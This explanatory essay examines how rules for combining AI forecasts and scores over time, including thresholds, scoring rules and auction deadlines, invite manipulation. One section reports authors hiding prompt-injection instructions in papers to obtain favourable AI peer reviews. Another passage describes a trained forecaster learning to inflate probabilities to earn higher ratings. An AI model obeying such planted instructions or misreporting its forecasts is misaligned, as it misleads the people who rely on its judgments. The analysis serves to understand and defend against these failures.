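# How rules for combining AI forecasts and scores over time create incentives to manipulate them

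## How a stream of AI forecasts becomes a decision

Governments, aid agencies and investors now act on forecasts that AI systems update daily, such as the chance of a flood, the date of the monsoon or the odds of an election result. Because the forecasts keep changing, an institution needs a rule for turning them into one action. It can use the latest forecast, average the forecasts over a month, or act as soon as any forecast is high enough. The rule it chooses determines who can profit by pushing the forecasts up or down, which day is best for doing so, and how much money or effort it will take.

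A *signal* is a forecast or score that an institution receives, here usually from an AI system. An *aggregation rule* turns signals from different times into one number or one decision, and the *decision* is whatever the institution does, which may be nothing. Suppose a food agency holds grain in reserve. Every day for 30 days, an AI system sends it the probability of a shortage, and the agency will release the grain if the forecast is at least 60%. This description leaves out which day's forecast has to reach 60%. With the same cutoff, an agency that looks only at day 30 and an agency that acts on the first high forecast can reach opposite decisions from the same 30 forecasts.

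Every rule for combining forecasts over time has three parts. The first is the weight given to each moment. The forecasting platform Metaculus combines its users' answers to a yes-or-no question by taking a median that gives recent forecasts more weight than old ones, while the agency that looks only at day 30 gives that day all the weight. The second part is how the period ends. A *hard close* comes at a fixed time, while a *soft close* moves back whenever there is late activity. The third part is how the total determines an action. The agency has chosen a *threshold*, a cutoff at which the decision changes abruptly, though it could instead release more grain the higher the forecast goes.

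Institutions have a good reason to like thresholds. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, argues in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that decision makers struggle to use the probability of one outcome on its own; they also need to know why the outcome is likely and what would make it less so. A threshold that everyone has accepted beforehand avoids this problem, at least when the forecast arrives, because nobody has to interpret the number then.

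### Forecasts that already move money

The clearest cases come from flood aid. OCHA, the United Nations' humanitarian office, defines "anticipatory action" in its *Guidance* (2025) on floods as acting ahead of a predicted hazard, and says it works best when the parties agree on thresholds or decision rules in advance. GiveDirectly's *How AI helped send cash just before floods hit in Nigeria* (2025) describes such a scheme in Kogi State during the 2024 flood season. The charity's partner, the hydrology firm JBA, turned forecasts from Google's AI-driven Flood Hub into maps of the land expected to flood. The threshold was predicted flooding of 20% of a community's area. Staff checked the forecasts every day and compared them with what residents saw of the river. Between 29 August and 6 October, the charity sent $105 each to 3,250 people, before the flood peaked on 21 October. Another 1,400 people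 received their money on 24 October because identity checks delayed payments in two wards.

A larger scheme followed in 2025 in Adamawa State, along the Benue River. According to the Anticipation Hub's *Nigeria's National After-Activation Review* (2025), its thresholds draw on Google's Flood Hub and the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), a hydrological forecasting service, and crossing them in September released $7 million. It is unclear how much AI contributed to this release, because the World Food Programme's *Anticipatory Action to Mitigate the Impact of Flooding in Nigeria* (2025) cites only a GloFAS forecast of at least 3,132 cubic metres of water per second at one point on the river within five days. The release also relied on Nigeria's hydrological and meteorological agencies, which confirmed the forecasts, as the Anticipation Hub (2025) reported that month. The flood came as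 predicted, but participants in a review workshop, summarised in OCHA's *Nigeria*, still put "multi-layered triggers" among their strongest priorities for the next season.

During 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent 38 million farmers an AI-based forecast of the monsoon's arrival four weeks ahead, according to the Human-Centered Weather Forecasts Initiative, which took part. The University of Chicago, which houses the initiative, describes the forecast as a probabilistic blend of two AI weather models, Google's NeuralGCM and the European AIFS, with historical rainfall statistics. AgriTimes' *Government pilots AI-based local monsoon forecasting to aid Kharif sowing* (2026) explains that the forecasts were meant to help farmers make sowing decisions. Each farmer decided separately, using their own cutoff if any, so nobody could change all those decisions at once by moving a forecast past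 a single threshold.

Traders also use AI forecasts. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder whose system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange for contracts on future events. More public money is also going into AI forecasting. Xinhua's *Philippine government boosts AI flood forecasting with 1-bln-peso funding* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the government released 1 billion pesos, about $16.4 million, for forecasts that should let authorities act before the water rises.

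### Scoring a forecaster

An institution that relies on forecasts wants to measure their accuracy, and it may also want to reward the forecaster for being right. The *Brier score* is commonly used for both. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

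If an AI system's evidence supports a 55% chance of a grain shortage and it reports 55%, its expected score is 0.55 × (1 − 0.55)² + 0.45 × (0 − 0.55)² = 0.2475, where lower is better. If it reports 60%, its expected score is 0.55 × 0.16 + 0.45 × 0.36 = 0.2500, which is worse. Reporting 50% is equally bad. A forecaster who believes *p* and reports *r* expects a score of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)². Only the second term depends on the report, and it is zero when the report is honest. This makes the rule a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster expects the best score by reporting her true probability.

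In the example, though, the penalty is only 0.0025 for exaggerating by five points and 0.0001 for exaggerating by one. A proper scoring rule guarantees that honesty is best for a forecaster who cares only about the score, but the advantage can be so small that a modest outside interest outweighs it.

Platforms can also lose the property through the way they add up scores. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) describes several such failures. A forecaster who wants to lower her average Brier score from 0.16 should skip every question whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%, even if she knows that probability exactly, because her expected score on it would be above 0.16. These uncertain questions are the ones where an institution most needs help. Metaculus avoids this problem in its AI tournaments by ranking bots on the sum of their scores,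 which rewards them for answering more questions. But Sempere and Lawsen found other distortions in Metaculus tournaments, where prizes for the top few places gave entrants a reason to misstate their probabilities in the hope of finishing first. They also proved that the rule then used by Good Judgment Open, another forecasting platform, was not proper.

### How good AI forecasters are

On current evidence, the best AI forecasters are about level with the best people. The main benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people the company Good Judgment has identified as unusually accurate. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, a post from the Forecasting Research Institute, put the human lead at 0.017 Brier points, or roughly a year of progress in language models. The institute's later post, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters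 on ForecastBench*, reported that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecaster median on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The comparison is weakened by its reliance on old human data, because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from them.

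Metaculus has bots and people forecast the same questions at the same time. Its professional forecasters beat a team of the top bots by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, and by 1.25 points in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a margin of 0.26 points for the summer season, far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Even so, four of the ten professionals individually outscored every bot.

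The tournament also showed that the method of combining forecasts matters a lot. The ten best bots nearly matched the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots trailed them by 12.08 points. Some systems combine forecasts internally. Stadie, Kang and colleagues (2025), at the investment firm Bridgewater, built a forecaster in which a supervising agent reconciles several conflicting forecasts of the same event into a single number. An institution that receives a single forecast may therefore be seeing the output of an aggregation rule it did not write.

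Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in human forecasting, disputes the finding of parity. In *Not So Fast*, the company objects that many of the supposed market questions are data look-ups, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, and that its clients bring it novel problems with little data. The objection has some force for the grain agency, because a shortage depends not just on rainfall and stock figures but also on export bans and wars, which a machine can't look up. The contests also differ from an agency's position because entrants gain from a good score and have nothing extra to gain from a high answer over a low one. The contests therefore measure accuracy when few people have a reason to distort the forecasts.

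### Who can move the number, and how

*Manipulation* is an action taken to move the aggregated number or the decision rather than to make the signal more accurate. The motive is a *stake*, which is what a person or system gains if the decision goes one way and not the other. If the agency opens its grain reserves and prices fall, a miller who buys grain gains and a merchant with a warehouse full of it loses. Aid schemes create stakes too. *The Price of Preparedness* (Labeille and Kirby, 2026) describes how the International Rescue Committee registered 1,300 households in Turkana, Kenya, for cash that depended on a government drought or flood indicator. The indicator never reached its threshold, so none of the households received anything.

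The most direct method is to misreport the signal: the evidence supports 55% and the system, or someone with access to it, sends 60%.

A manipulator can instead tamper with the forecaster's inputs. Sempere and Lawsen describe a case from the betting site PredictIt. In 2017 an unknown group called Delphi Analytica published a poll that put the musician Kid Rock ahead of Debbie Stabenow, a sitting senator from Michigan. The price of a share in Stabenow's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before ending the day at 70. The political scientist Michael McDonald thought the motive was more likely a prank, with market profit secondary. Delphi Analytica denied that it meant to move the market. The bettors were human, but an AI forecaster that searches the news would find the same poll. Local reports could also be falsified. In Kogi, the residents who monitored the water levels lived in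 the communities that stood to be paid. GiveDirectly describes scammers who charged fake registration fees, but no attempt to trigger the payments falsely. The residents' reports also caught early floods that the AI forecasts alone might have missed.

The remaining method is to change the outcome itself. The miller could spread panic buying until a shortage becomes a real threat, much as a trader on a prediction market such as Polymarket might trade an asset to move the price that determines a contract's payout. A forecast can also change its outcome without a manipulator, as when an alarming Ebola forecast prompts a response that saves lives and makes the forecast wrong. Scoring doesn't protect against deliberately caused outcomes, because a system that reported 60% before the miller caused a shortage will earn a better Brier score than one that reported 55%.

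Outsiders with a stake will mostly try to influence the AI system's inputs or the outcomes it forecasts, because they can't change the forecasts it reports. The system's developer can change them, and might do so to please a client, outdo a rival, or profit from a position in the grain market.

The AI system owns no grain, but it was trained to earn high scores, which can act as a stake. Suppose the developer trains it partly on ratings from agency staff, who rate bold forecasts that led to a release above cautious ones that led to nothing. Each round of training then strengthens whatever earned the higher ratings, until the system reports 60% where the evidence supports 55%. **A trained system can follow an incentive without intending to deceive anyone.** It need not have any concept of the agency, the threshold or the grain. Something similar can happen to people. Sempere and Lawsen warn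 that forecasters may take a flawed reward scheme as feedback on their work and gradually adapt to it without trying to exploit it. Intention still matters in practice, because a system with no grasp of the rule will tend to exaggerate in the same direction every day, and comparing its forecasts with outcomes can reveal this. A system that understood the rule could exaggerate only on the day that affected the decision.

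### What it costs to change a decision

Whoever the manipulator is, the basic calculation is the same. Let *S* be the stake, *q* the probability of the desired decision if nobody interferes, *q′* the probability after the interference, and *C* the full cost, including effort, lost score and the expected penalty for being caught. Manipulation pays when

*S* × (*q′* − *q*) > *C*.

If the miller would gain $100,000 from a release, and a planted report would raise its probability from 10% to 40%, the report is worth up to $30,000 to the miller. A change in the signal that is large enough to alter the decision is *pivotal*. A change with no chance of being pivotal is worth nothing, however large. The aggregation rule usually doesn't affect *S*, but it does affect how far a given amount of manipulation moves the probability of the decision and how much manipulation is needed.

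Now put numbers on the grain agency. The honest forecast is 55% on each of the 30 days, so without interference there is no release. Shifting one day's forecast by one point costs *c*. (A flat price per point is a simplification. Under the Brier score alone, a five-point lie costs 25 times as much as a one-point lie, but the price of planting false reports or leaning on a developer need not follow that curve.)

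If only the last day counts, the manipulator has to lift the forecast from 55% to 60% on day 30, and any money spent on the other 29 days is wasted. Lifting it costs 5*c*, so the manipulation is profitable if the stake is larger than 5*c*.

If any day counts, one forecast of 60% releases the grain, and the cost is again 5*c*. But the manipulator can now choose among 30 days, and in practice the cost per point will vary between them. It may be lower on a day when a data feed is down or the analyst who checks the inputs is on leave. If *c*ₜ is the cost per point on day *t*, manipulation costs 5*c*₃₀ under the last-day rule and five times the smallest *c*ₜ of the month under the any-day rule. The second amount can't be higher than the first and will usually be lower.

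The any-day rule also requires the agency to guard against false forecasts on all 30 days instead of only the last. A false forecast on day 12 sends the grain out of the warehouse before a correction on day 13, whereas under the last-day rule it does no harm if the forecast on day 30 is honest. In return, the agency can act sooner. GiveDirectly's scheme in Kogi was close to an any-day rule, with daily checks and payment once a forecast crossed the threshold. Waiting until the last day of the flood season would have delivered the cash after the flood.

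## Thresholds: why cutoffs concentrate manipulation

The grain agency's decision changes only at 60%, whether it acts on the last forecast or on any high one. Suppose again that the miller gains $100,000 if the agency releases the grain. When the honest forecast is 59%, raising it by one point is worth $100,000 to the miller. At 40% or 75%, an extra point is worth nothing because it doesn't change the decision.

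If the agency instead released grain in proportion to the forecast, from none at 0% to all of it at 100%, and the miller's gain rose in step, an extra point would be worth $1,000 wherever the forecast started. Averaged over the whole-number forecasts from 0% to 99%, an extra point is also worth $1,000 under the cutoff, because it gains the miller $100,000 in one case out of a hundred. But under the cutoff the miller can wait for that case, and a rough idea of the forecast is enough to recognise it. If the miller expects the deciding forecast to follow a bell curve centred on 55%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the forecast has about a 5% chance of landing between 59% and 60%, so an extra point is worth about $5,300. If the curve is centred on 40%, an extra point is worth about $4.

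The straight line also rewards lying. Suppose the developer of the AI system shares the miller's interest, and a lie of *d* points costs the developer $250 × *d*² in lost score and expected penalties. Under the straight line, the most profitable lie is always two points, whatever the evidence supports, so the agency can easily spot the exaggeration and subtract it. Under the cutoff, closing a gap of *d* points pays whenever 250*d*² is less than 100,000, or when the gap is under 20 points. The developer therefore reports 60% for every honest forecast between 40% and 60%, and reports all other forecasts truthfully. The agency can't correct this by subtraction, because a report of 60% could stand for almost any forecast in that range.

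The same cliff appears in binary contracts and in the test scores that AI developers set as limits for releasing a model.

### Bonuses and the timing of effort

When results add up over several periods, a cutoff also affects when people make an effort. For example, a saleswoman earns a $10,000 bonus if she makes ten sales in two months. In the second month, she will make four sales without trying. Extra sales get harder to find, so *e* of them cost her $500 × *e*² in effort. She could instead be paid a commission of $1,000 per sale, which would also give her $10,000 for ten sales.

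| Sales in month one | Extra sales needed for the bonus | Cost of closing the gap | Extra sales she makes for the bonus | Extra sales she makes for the commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | $12,500 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | $8,000 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | $2,000 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | $0 | 0 | 1 |

With the bonus, she works hardest when the target is just within reach. If she is one sale further behind, she gives up, and once she is sure of reaching the target, she has a reason to hold back new orders until the next bonus period. With the commission, her first month's sales don't affect how hard she works afterward. The next sale always pays $1,000, so she makes the one extra sale that costs her $500 but not the second, which would cost another $1,500.

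Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987) showed in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* when this kind of straight-line pay is the best an employer can offer. In their model, a worker acts many times and sees her results as she goes. The best scheme pays a fixed amount for each kind of result every time it occurs, regardless of order. Her past results never change what the next one is worth, so she has no reason to speed up or slow down. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute this finding partly to the worker's many options, which would let her exploit a complicated scheme.

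The proof needs strong assumptions. The worker must have constant absolute risk aversion, meaning that her attitude to a given gamble doesn't depend on how much she has already earned. In the continuous-time version, she controls the average rate at which results accumulate but not how much they fluctuate, and the fluctuations follow a normal distribution. A given amount of effort must also be equally burdensome at every date. This often fails for a manipulator, who will prefer a day when the analyst is on leave even if every point pays the same. Straight-line pay also removes only the incentive to move effort between dates, so the worker still has a reason to inflate the total.

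When the worker acts only once, the case for the straight line is much weaker. A survey, *Incentives Between Firms and Within*, describes a result by James Mirrlees in which a cutoff comes close to ideal. The employer pays a good wage unless output falls below a very low level, in which case the wage is very bad. The worker almost always gets the good wage but still works for fear of the bad one. If she could watch her output accumulate, though, she could relax after a good start. Edmans and Gabaix later derived similarly simple contracts without assuming the special utility function, normal noise or continuous time, for workers who see each period's random shock before they act.

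### Evidence from sales departments

The field evidence comes from people, mostly salespeople. Oyer (1998), in *Fiscal year ends and nonlinear incentive contracts*, studied American firms between 1985 and 1992. Because firms end their fiscal years in different months, Oyer could separate fiscal-year effects from seasonal ones. Revenue tended to rise in the last fiscal quarter and dip in the first, as it would if salespeople and executives were chasing annual targets. Company totals can't show whether people moved orders between years or worked harder near the end. A decade later, Steenburgh used records of individual salespeople at one large company and concluded that lump-sum bonuses mainly made them work harder. That is a good reason for an employer to keep a target, but it is less reassuring for an institution that receives forecasts, because the extra work near a cutoff may go into manipulating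 the number compared with it.

*The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin, 2014) found that salespeople at a leading vendor of business software gamed the timing of their deals. The data covered nearly 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over seven years, with an average deal of about $350,000 (Kwak, 2014, *The Cost of Comp Plans*). The vendor's commission rate rose as a salesperson's sales accumulated. According to *Sales "bunching" and high-powered commission rates* (2013), a typical scheme pays 5% for sales of $500,000 and 8% for $1 million. If the rate applies to everything sold in the quarter, a salesperson earns $50,000 by closing two $500,000 deals in separate quarters and $80,000 by closing them in the same one.

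For each deal, Larkin calculated what the salesperson would have earned if the deal had closed a quarter earlier or later, and estimated the extra discount the customer received when the timing suited the salesperson. These discounts cost the vendor 6–8% of revenue, about as much as it paid in commissions. About 75% of sales closed on the last day of a quarter, but that alone proves little, because executives also chase quarterly results and customers learn to wait for the discounts, as a reader with 25 years in the industry pointed out in a comment on Kwak's post. The estimate of lost revenue is stronger evidence because it depends on how much each salesperson gained from the timing.

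The vendor lost money from this gaming, and its customers got some of the benefit. Kwak suggests that firms may keep such schemes because they make salespeople work harder, or because experienced salespeople would see any replacement as a pay cut.

People who administer a cutoff may also have a stake in it. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, used data from 244 firms to study sales managers who were close to their own quotas. These managers gain from keeping weak subordinates and lowering those subordinates' targets. Benson estimated that this motive explained 13–15% of the quota adjustments and retentions among poor performers. An official who can adjust the grain agency's 60% cutoff after seeing the forecasts therefore needs as much oversight as the developer.

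### When the institution moves the cutoff

An institution that expects manipulation can change its rule in advance. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and Contestant sees it and can change her features, at a cost, before Jury applies it. For example, a school might select students by the number of books in their parents' home, which parents can raise by filling the attic with unread books. Contestant receives 1 if Jury accepts her and −1 if not, minus the cost of any changes, so she will turn a rejection into an acceptance if doing so costs less than 2. Jury wants to classify people correctly by their original features.

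Suppose a bank wants to lend to people with a true credit score above 60. A loan is worth $1,000 to each applicant, and raising the score by one point costs $100. If the bank sets its cutoff at 60, anyone with a true score above 50 can profitably raise it to 60. So the bank sets the cutoff at 70 instead. Applicants between 60 and 70 then raise their scores to 70, those below 60 would have to spend more than the loan is worth, and the bank lends to exactly the people it wanted. Hardt and colleagues proved that a shifted cutoff of this kind is the best rule for a family of costs they call separable, where each set of features has a price and a person who moves to a more expensive set pays only the difference.

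**The bank regains its accuracy at the applicants' expense.** Someone with a true score of 61 now spends $900 to get a loan that an honest system would have given her for free. Jury's payoff doesn't include this expense. The outcome is worse if applicants face different costs. An applicant who can buy points at $50 each climbs from 51 to 70 and gets a loan she shouldn't have. Meanwhile, the bank rejects a qualified applicant who stays at 64 because she would have to pay $200 a point.

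Similarly, if the grain agency expects forecasts to be inflated by five points and raises its cutoff to 65%, a district with an uninflated forecast of 62% gets no grain.

*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) criticizes the assumption of separable costs because it implies that between any two sets of features, the move in at least one direction is free, which seems unrealistic. But Hardt and colleagues showed that with general costs, even finding a nearly optimal rule can be computationally intractable. Still, in a test on spam from the Brazilian social network Apontador, their method beat a standard classifier once there was a small amount of gaming, even when the assumed costs were somewhat wrong.

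Hardt and colleagues think keeping the cutoff secret is a fragile alternative, because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from past decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models applicants who have to estimate the rule from those decisions. Secrecy can then make a shifted cutoff fail, because qualified applicants who wrongly think they need only 65 stop there, and the bank turns them down.

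Some changes people make to pass a test are worthwhile in themselves, as when a student raises her exam score by learning the material. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) treats gaming and real improvement as different responses to an announced rule. Institutions should try to make improvement an easier way to meet the threshold than gaming.

### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

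Scientific publishing provides direct evidence of people gaming AI evaluations. Conferences and journals either accept or reject a paper, and some of their reviewers have a language model read it for them. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that authors were hiding instructions to such models in their manuscripts. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) analysed 18 cases on the preprint site arXiv, with instructions ranging from a plain demand for a positive review to a detailed framework for the evaluation. The paper rejects the defence that the instructions were meant to catch reviewers who broke the rules by using AI, because they consistently served the authors' interests. Eighteen cases is a small number, but authors can remove such instructions before posting a paper, so some attempts will not appear in public archives.

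*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, found little evidence that the attempts affected official outcomes. In experiments, however, the AI reviewers were often easy to influence, though some models resisted hidden instructions much better than others. Influencing a reviewer doesn't require hidden text. In an experiment the survey describes, Yang and colleagues repeatedly rewrote a paper's presentation in response to an AI reviewer's comments, leaving its scientific evidence unchanged. The attack succeeded 75.1% of the time and raised scores by an average of 1.21 points out of ten. A detector that searches for hidden instructions would not catch it.

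The survey also covers a study of ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference. Russo Latona and colleagues estimated that at least 15.8% of the reviews there were AI-assisted, and that these were slightly more lenient than other reviews of the same papers. Papers that received an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted, and the difference was 4.9 points for borderline papers. The researchers inferred which reviews were AI-assisted, and the gap could have appeared without any manipulation. But it suggests that a small increase in scores, whatever its cause, matters most for papers near the acceptance cutoff.

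Conferences responded with punishments. In 2025, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) said that hiding a prompt to obtain a favourable AI review is scientific misconduct, even when reviewers aren't allowed to use AI (quoted in Willison 2025). It compared the practice to bribing a reviewer who isn't supposed to take bribes. For 2026, ICML banned prompt injection by authors and began using detectors, but exempted prompts that only reveal whether a reviewer used AI. It also announced "cascading desk rejections" for abuses including prompt injection, so an offence in one paper could lead ICML to reject its authors' other papers.

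The organisers then used hidden instructions themselves. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML marked every submission with hidden text that would make a language model insert two chosen phrases into its review. The marks exposed 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. The conference rejected 497 papers belonging to these reviewers because they had broken that agreement, not because they were caught manipulating reviews of their own papers. NeurIPS, another large conference, also hid prompts in papers that year. The computer scientist Sören Auer objected that a trap presuming bad faith damages the trust that reviewing depends on (*Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, The Transmitter, 2026).

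The AAAI-26 conference reduced the incentive to manipulate reviews. According to Wang and colleagues, each of its 22,977 fully reviewed papers received an AI review, labelled as such, with no score or recommendation. An author could still try to influence the people who read the review, but there was no AI-produced number to push over a cutoff.

Scores used to screen for AI-written text have a similar problem. In an audit of 969 position papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a detector gave 28.2% the maximum AI score when run on whole documents. Analysing the text in 100-word windows cut the high-confidence share to 12.7%. With a cutoff near the top of the scale, the choice between these methods would change the outcome for about 150 papers. Controlled studies in the survey show that writers can lower such scores by paraphrasing, though few researchers have tracked what authors do after a conference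 adopts a detector.

### When the answer has to be yes or no

Institutions often need a cutoff because some decisions can't sensibly be made by degrees. A conference must accept or reject a paper, and a partial evacuation may be worse than none. The grain agency can instead release a quarter of its reserve when the forecast reaches each of 45%, 55%, 65% and 75%. Each step is then worth $25,000 to the miller instead of $100,000. With the same developer's costs as before, the most profitable lie is never more than ten points, whereas under the single cutoff it could be nearly 20. But small lies are now profitable over a wider range, from 35% to 75%.

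If the agency can't release part of the reserve, it can release all of it with a probability that depends on the forecast. For example, it could release nothing when the forecast is below 50%, release everything when it is above 70%, and in between hold a lottery in which the chance of release rises by five percentage points for each point of the forecast. Each extra point in that range is worth $5,000 to the miller, and the most profitable lie is again never more than ten points. The agency could get the same effect by drawing the cutoff at random between 50% and 70% after the forecast arrives. A gradual response also avoids the problem that, with a sharp cutoff, there may be no forecast that is still correct once the agency has acted on it.

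A lottery near a well-chosen cutoff loses little money because mistakes there cost little. Suppose a release costs $6 million and prevents $10 million of harm if a shortage occurs, so it breaks even when the probability of a shortage is 60%. At a probability of 58%, a release loses an expected $200,000, and the lottery results in a release 40% of the time, for an average loss of $80,000. At a probability of 40%, a release would lose an expected $2 million, but the lottery never results in one.

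The harder objection to randomisation is about fairness. Araldo, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies*, rule out randomised payments to individuals in their model because they consider them unacceptable from a government. Instead, a different kind of uncertainty deters manipulation. Their regulator learns what a person is like from her past choices, so anyone who wants a larger subsidy has to keep acting against her own preferences, and the gain from pretending shrinks as types of people become harder to tell apart. They support this with a proof and simulations based on London travel data, but not a trial. The deterrent also depends on deception being hard to sustain, which is less likely when a developer can add two points to every forecast by changing a line of code.

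For food aid, human review of forecasts near the cutoff is easier to defend than a lottery. The agency could have analysts check the inputs behind every forecast between 50% and 70% before acting. But a manipulator could then avoid the check by pushing the forecast to 71%, so the agency would also have to check forecasts above 70%, which would otherwise release the grain automatically.

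## Deadlines: fixed, extended and random endings in auctions

A manipulator who changes a forecast just before the deadline leaves analysts no time to check it. The best evidence on this problem comes from online auctions, where nearly all the bidders were people. Unlike a forecast, a bid commits the bidder to pay, but in both cases someone can gain by acting so late that nobody else has time to respond.

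On eBay and Amazon around 2000, a bidder entered the most she was willing to pay, and the site raised her bid only as far as needed to keep her in the lead. If she entered $100 and her strongest rival entered $60, she won and paid $60 plus a small increment. Economists call this a *second-price auction* with *proxy bidding*, because the second-highest bid determines the price and the site bids on each person's behalf. eBay advised people to enter their true maximum early and leave it there. If everyone did so, timing wouldn't matter, because a bidder could lose only to someone willing to pay more.

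### eBay and Amazon

eBay and Amazon ran almost the same auction with different endings. eBay had a hard close, meaning the auction ended at a fixed time. Amazon had a soft close, under which any bid in the last ten minutes extended the auction until ten minutes had passed without a bid. Roth and Ockenfels (2002), in *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions*, used this difference as a natural experiment. They collected 480 auctions with 2,279 bidders, completed between October 1999 and January 2000. Each site supplied 120 auctions for computers and 120 for antiques.

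Late bidding, or "sniping", was far more common on eBay. Ockenfels and Roth (2006), in *Late and multiple bidding in second price Internet auctions*, report that 55% of the eBay auctions received a bid in the last ten minutes, while only 11% of the Amazon auctions did and so ran past their scheduled end. In the last minute, the figures were 37% and 0.4%. (For Amazon, they measured each bid against the deadline that applied when it arrived, since otherwise no bid could ever fall in the last ten minutes.)

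Roth and Ockenfels measured bidders' experience by feedback ratings, which roughly track how many transactions a person has completed. More experienced bidders were more likely to bid late on eBay but less likely to on Amazon, although the Amazon effect was weaker (p = 0.059). If sniping were just a beginner's mistake, experience should have reduced it on both sites. The pattern on eBay may be more complicated, though. *The Timing of Bid Placement and Extent of Multiple Bidding*, which covers 15 categories of consumer products on eBay, found experienced bidders more active at both the start and the end of auctions than in the middle.

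Buyers and sellers chose which site to use, and eBay had many more of both, so some of the gap may be due to differences in the people rather than the rules. The opposite effects of experience are harder to explain this way.

### Why bidders wait

Some bidders ignored eBay's advice and raised their bids only when someone outbid them. Suppose a collector would pay up to $21 for a lamp but has entered only $1. A rival who would pay $15 will lose if she bids early, because the collector will outbid her, but if she bids in the last second, she gets the lamp for little more than $1.

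Experts may also wait so that they don't reveal what they know. When a well-known dealer bids on an antique, other bidders learn that it is probably genuine. If the dealer bids at the last moment, they learn this too late to use it. In the original sample, 59% of eBay's antiques auctions received a bid in the last five minutes, compared with 40% of its computer auctions. On Amazon, the figure was about 3% for both. A later sample of 308 eBay auctions showed no such difference, perhaps because eBay had opened a separate site for dealers and auction houses.

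Ockenfels and Roth also proved that waiting can pay when everyone is sophisticated and nobody has secret information. In a simple version of their model, Ana and Ben each value the lamp at $21, and the minimum price is $1. Early bids always arrive. A bid at the last moment arrives with probability 0.8, and nobody can respond to it. (The example ignores the small increment.)

If both enter $21 early, the price rises to $21 and the winner gains nothing. If both wait and then enter $21, there are four possible results:

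| Late bids that arrive | Probability | Price | Ana's profit | Ben's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.64 | $21 | $0 | $0 |
| Only Ana's | 0.16 | $1 | $20 | $0 |
| Only Ben's | 0.16 | $1 | $0 | $20 |
| Neither | 0.04 | No sale | $0 | $0 |

Each of them therefore expects to gain 0.8 × 0.2 × $20 = $3.20 by waiting, and nothing from an early bidding war. Neither can do better by bidding early, because the other would see the bid and enter $21 while there was still time. They can both wait without discussing it or agreeing to it. The seller's expected revenue falls from $21 to $13.76. Of the missing $7.24, Ana and Ben gain $6.40 between them, and the other $0.84 is lost because the lamp sometimes doesn't sell.

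This arrangement benefits bidders only if late bids sometimes fail to arrive. If a late bid arrives with probability *p*, each bidder expects to gain *p*(1 − *p*) × $20, which is zero when every bid arrives. The sniping service eSnipe reported that 4.5% of its bids failed in September 2000. At that rate, waiting would be worth only about $0.86 to each bidder.

A soft close removes this arrangement. Suppose again that only Ana's late bid arrives. Under the hard close, that earned her $20. Now her bid extends the auction, which gives Ben ten more minutes to bid $21, and her profit disappears. Waiting still carries a 20% risk that her bid won't arrive, but it no longer gives her a chance of a cheap win.

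The full proof also has to rule out waiting for a later extension. Every new bid must beat the last by at least the increment, and nobody will bid more than $21, so there is some last possible extension. Ana and Ben will both bid early in that one, because bidding late is risky and gains them nothing. They therefore have no reason to wait in the extension before it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier extension and to the original auction. Ockenfels and Roth assume that a bidder who would make no profit either way prefers to win, and they warn that other reasonable assumptions can lead to different results. They don't claim that a soft close eliminates every reason for bidding late.

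A soft close also has a drawback, because experts may stop looking for valuable items in such auctions. In Roth and Ockenfels's model of the antiques market, a dealer's bid shows that an item is genuine, and a soft close always leaves a collector time to outbid him, so the dealer never wins. Partly for this reason, Roth and Ockenfels did not recommend one ending for all sellers.

### The closing rule in the laboratory

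A laboratory experiment can remove the differences between eBay's users and Amazon's. In *An experimental analysis of ending rules in Internet auctions* (Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth, 2005), 180 participants bid in pairs for imaginary goods. The computer gave each bidder a private value between $6 and $10, and the winner received that value in cash, minus the price. Each participant played only one type of auction, repeatedly and against changing opponents. The analysis covers the first 18 rounds because a matching error spoiled the last two in one treatment.

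Three of the four treatments had an early stage, which continued until nobody wanted to bid, followed by a late stage with one chance to bid. Under the soft close, a successful late bid restarted the early stage. Under the two hard closes, the auction ended after the late stage. Late bids had a 20% risk of being lost under the soft close and one of the hard closes, and no risk under the other hard close. The fourth treatment was a sealed-bid auction, in which each person submitted one bid without seeing the other's.

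| Ending | Chance that a late bid arrives | Bidders who bid late, by round 18 | Early price as a share of final price, after experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft close | 80% | About 10% | More than 90% |
| Hard close | 80% | About 50% | About 70% |
| Hard close | 100% | About 80% | Less than 50% |

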